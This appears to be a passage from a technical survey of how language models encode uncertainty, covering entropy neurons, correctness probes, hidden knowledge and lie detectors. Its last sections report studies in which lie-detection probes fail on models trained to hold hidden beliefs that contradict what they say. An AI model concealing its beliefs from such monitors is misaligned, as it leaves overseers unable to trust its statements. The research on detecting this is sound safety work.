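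Later work supports caution about identifying entropy neurons by their weights alone. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, where they can't act through it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training, and concludes that they can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. That goes a little too far, because neurons with similar weights could still be more or less active after post-training.

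Entropy neurons help explain how a model can adjust its confidence without changing its answer, but they don't distinguish missing knowledge from open choices. They can flatten the distribution in the same way for the forgotten lake and the coin.

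## Probes that predict whether an answer will be right

A developer who only wants to withhold wrong answers may be able to train a probe to distinguish hidden states from right and wrong answers, without finding out why the model is unsure. Such probes often detect errors better than the model's output does, and some researchers conclude that models encode knowledge that their answers don't reflect.

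### Three things a probe can predict

A truth probe classifies a finished statement, such as "The largest lake in Sweden is Vättern", as true or false, no matter who wrote it. A correctness probe classifies an answer the model itself has given as right or wrong. A question-only probe is applied before the model answers and predicts whether the answer will be right.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with "Vänern" seven times out of ten and incorrectly with "Vättern" the other three. A perfect question-only probe predicts a 70% chance of a correct answer every time, because the question never changes. A perfect correctness probe gives 100% to the seven right answers and 0% to the three wrong ones. An imperfect correctness probe can still do well without any information about lakes if the model's errors are mostly guesses, because it only has to detect guessing.

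None of these probes is designed to distinguish a fact the model doesn't know, as in the lake example, from a random outcome, as in the coin example, since a guess between two equally plausible answers is right half the time in both cases. Most of the studies avoid this problem by using only questions with one right answer.

### Where in the answer the signal is

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten sets of questions. The models answered in free text, for example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the prompt or of the whole reply. Orgad and colleagues also read the tokens that determine whether the reply is right, in this case "Hartford".

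On trivia questions, a linear probe on the post-trained Mistral had an AUC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the end of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer. The signal weakened as the model started writing, then peaked at the answer.

The table shows how much the probe adds to the model's output probabilities by comparing it with a simple score, the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the exact answer. All figures are AUCs on the trivia questions.

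| Model | Lowest token probability | Probe at the answer | Probe at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On trivia at least, the probe is no better than a pretrained model's output probabilities at predicting whether the model's answer will be right. The probe does better only after post-training, because the output probabilities become less informative while the hidden states stay about as informative as before.

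On some other tasks, the probe is clearly better than the lowest token probability at predicting correctness, even in pretrained models. On arithmetic problems, the probe's AUC for Llama was 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the lowest token probability. On sentences where the task is to identify which of two professions "she" or "he" refers to, the figures were 0.91 and 0.53. Models tend to follow gender stereotypes on these sentences, so they can assign high probability to wrong answers. The probe may have learned to detect when the stereotype leads to a wrong answer.

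### Poor transfer and stubborn mistakes

A probe that detected correctness in general should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each set of questions and tested it on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a score calculated from the answer's logits, which needs no training. The scoring also favored the probes, because an AUC of 0.3, which means that a probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, was counted as 0.7. A user would have no way of knowing that the ranking should be reversed.

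Probes transferred better between similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models represent correctness in several ways, depending on the skill a task requires. The results would look the same if each probe had learned the typical signs of error in one kind of question.

They also had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the post-trained Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and the correct Blaenavon once. For the two pretrained models, probes had an AUC of about 0.90 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 for questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time. The hidden states therefore contain much more information about whether the model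 is guessing than about whether it has settled on a wrong answer.

Still, the model seems to contain some information about the right answer. When the probe chose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions. These groups exaggerate the benefit because the researchers selected questions on which the model did not prefer the right answer. When the model's usual answer is wrong, picking a different one cannot lower accuracy.

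### Measuring hidden knowledge

Detecting a guess is not the same as knowing the answer, so Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare answers to the same question. They pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and define the model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The score can come from the model's output or from a probe on its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if a probe's average K over many questions is clearly higher than that of any score based on the output. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so the subject's fame and the question's difficulty make no difference within the pair.

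The researchers tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the right answer was missing, the researchers added it. Here are Gemma's scores for the question "Which company produces the Volvo B58 bus?" B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

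| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

P(True) is the model's own judgement of each answer, as in Kadavath and colleagues' study. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, which counts as full knowledge. But it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, barely more than it gives "BMW Group", so a perfect ranking doesn't imply a confident judgement.

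Across the three models and four kinds of question, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. For example, if the output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% higher K would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, while the output scores were used without training. P(True) was the best output score throughout, and Kadavath and colleagues found that it improves when the prompt contains solved examples. Under the definition, the probe must beat every possible output score, but the researchers tested only three. All three models had also been post-trained, so the gap may be smaller in pretrained models, as it was for Orgad and colleagues' trivia questions.

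On 9% of all questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when it was added to the candidates. This is especially surprising because the probe was trained on right answers that the model gave most readily and wrong ones that came from more random sampling. That training could have taught it merely to prefer likely answers, but then it would have put the missing answer near the bottom. However, the added answers came from a database and the others from the model, so the probe might have favoured the database's wording.

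The practical gain is small so far. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Predicting success from the question

A probe that reads only the question can save the computation of writing an answer that is likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues trained a whole model to make this prediction. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, make it without training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as a reply, and measure the probability of "Yes". They use the logit lens to read this probability at every layer and at several positions, so that the score also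 draws on earlier stages of the computation. They then average the results, giving most weight to the last layer and the last token.

The tests covered trivia, school science and school mathematics, and a question counted as answerable if the model's most likely answer was right. The average AUC was 0.60 for Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5 14B, all post-trained. Using only the last layer and last token gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61, so the earlier hidden states improved prediction for the two larger models but not for the smallest.

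These scores are better than chance but too low to rely on for deciding when a model should abstain. On trivia the method scored 0.65 to 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 to 0.77 of Orgad and colleagues' trained probes at the end of the question, though the models differ. Its main advantage is speed. For Qwen on mathematics, it took 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUC of 0.67, while the best method that requires the model to write an answer first took 25 seconds and had an AUC of 0.69. A system could use it to decide when to search for documents or pass a question to a larger model, because an occasional wrong decision there does little harm.

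Such a method may measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what the tested model knows. On the mathematics problems, an entropy score calculated from the question, without asking the model about its abilities, did about as well as this method for Llama and Qwen and clearly better for Phi-3. Kadavath and colleagues ran a better test by comparing two models trained on different text, and found only a small effect of each model's own knowledge.

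### Invented history in Classical Chinese

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model whose computation contains signs of ignorance also learns to express doubt. They trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. It had no post-training, so anything it wrote about its own ignorance would have come from next-token prediction alone.

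They wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that add an invented detail to a real event. In one of the mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. The average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. The model predicted invented history less well, but it continued the story as if nothing were wrong. In another prompt, the explorer Zhang Qian brings the art of flying back from India, and in one continuation the emperor is greatly pleased.

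During training, the ratio between the perplexities of invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50. The share of replies to unfamiliar questions that contained phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of" stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. However, the ratio was measured on only three prompts of each kind, and the difference between real and invented events on those prompts was still not significant at the end of training (p = 0.27). The result for all 92 prompts is solid, but it covers only the finished model.

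Phrases of doubt were more common after familiar questions (8.3%) than after unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The researchers attribute this to polite formulas in old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. They call the difference suggestive because it comes from seven stages of a single training run.

They repeated the tests on four sizes of GPT-2 and three Japanese models, with 30 prompts of each kind. Perplexity separated real from invented events in all but the two smallest Japanese models, but no model expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The tests of expressed doubt used 10 to 30 questions per model, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

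Chen, Lian and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training, but they didn't train any model to say it. A simpler explanation for their results is that a historical chronicle that reports a marvel usually goes on with the story, so a good predictor should do the same. Their "internal" signal comes from the output probabilities, not from hidden states. It shows that the prompt was improbable, which could be because the model knows the history or because flying ministers are rare in any text.

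### Questions nobody can answer

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four post-trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 200 questions. Half had known answers, including odd facts such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The other half had no known answers because they were about invented people, events or publications, the future, or private matters. The average entropy of the tokens in a reply separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.76. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, which means they tended to state more confidence on the questions without known answers.

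The low figures for stated confidence may result from how they were calculated. According to the paper's appendix, the AUC for signals such as entropy compares answerable with unanswerable questions, not right with wrong replies. A correct, fully confident reply that an invented treaty never existed would lower such a score. Such replies could have been common, because 75.8% of all replies were acceptable. Even if every answerable question got a right answer, at least half of the replies to the unanswerable ones must have been acceptable. If the researchers calculated the confidence figures in the same way, they don't show that the models were most confident when inventing things.

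Entropy was useful for choosing which replies to check. Checking the riskiest 30% raised accuracy to 90.2% when replies were ranked by entropy, compared with 87.6% when they were ranked by length. Entropy failed on references, because the models wrote invented ones fluently and with low entropy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether invented replies have higher or lower entropy, since two of its figure captions contradict each other.

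The same questions tended to raise entropy in all four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. Mason and Anand see this as a strength because the signal doesn't depend on one model's quirks. But it also makes the test less useful for finding out what a particular model has learned. Questions about invented people are unanswerable for every model, so the test can't distinguish whether the signal reflects one model's ignorance or the strangeness of the question.

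They also prove that a model can't always be honest if its reply depends only on the question. A model asked what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't, but the same question produces the same probabilities in both cases. The proof is correct, but it assumes the model is the same whether or not the study exists. If the study existed, the training text might mention it, and training would then produce a different model.

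### Truth or something that resembles it

A further difficulty is that a truth probe may detect some other difference between true and false statements, such as how familiar they are or how close they are to what most people believe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two well-known methods. One, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a classifier on statements labelled true or false. The other, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels and looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. In tests on LLaMA 30B (also described in their summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*), both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways".

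Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. One such problem is that truth isn't the only property that a statement and its negation can't share. If most people believe a statement, they don't believe its negation, so a method that looks for opposites could pick out popular opinion instead of truth.

One reply is that more varied training data would force a probe to ignore such substitutes. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bürger and others as evidence that this can help. A later paper that Bürger co-wrote, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers had three models answer as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially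 at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. That comparison is fairer because a probe can otherwise succeed by recognising the character. The researchers call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other properties.

Another remedy is to give the probe more than two classes. A true-or-false probe must label every statement true or false, even one about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise three assumptions behind existing methods and propose a multiclass probe.

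Larger models might also represent truth more clearly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt had induced the lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But the probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

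These failures count most against probes that are said to detect truth or lies in general. They count less against a correctness probe that a developer trains and uses on one kind of question, and hardly at all against Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of answers to a single question.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

Even when a probe detects what its makers intended, that information may play no part in the model's answer. On the Volvo question, for example, the probe used information in Gemma's hidden states to rank "Volvo Buses" first, but Gemma still gave "BMW" a probability of 76%.

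Timing may explain this. The probe reads a hidden state computed after the answer is in the text, whereas the model has to choose its first word before that. Once "Volvo Buses" is in the text, the model can use attention to connect the bus with its maker, much as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. Gekhman and colleagues make a similar comparison with having a word on the tip of one's tongue. P(True) is also computed from a finished answer, and in every test it ranked answers better than the model's probability of writing them did. On this account, the knowledge becomes readable only once someone supplies the answer, so the model isn't withholding it.

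Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier studies in which changing the hidden states made a model answer correctly where it had failed. But their own experiments, like those of Orgad and colleagues, only read the hidden states, so neither study shows whether a model uses the information a correctness probe detects. The evidence of use is stronger for signals that arise before the answer, such as the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2.
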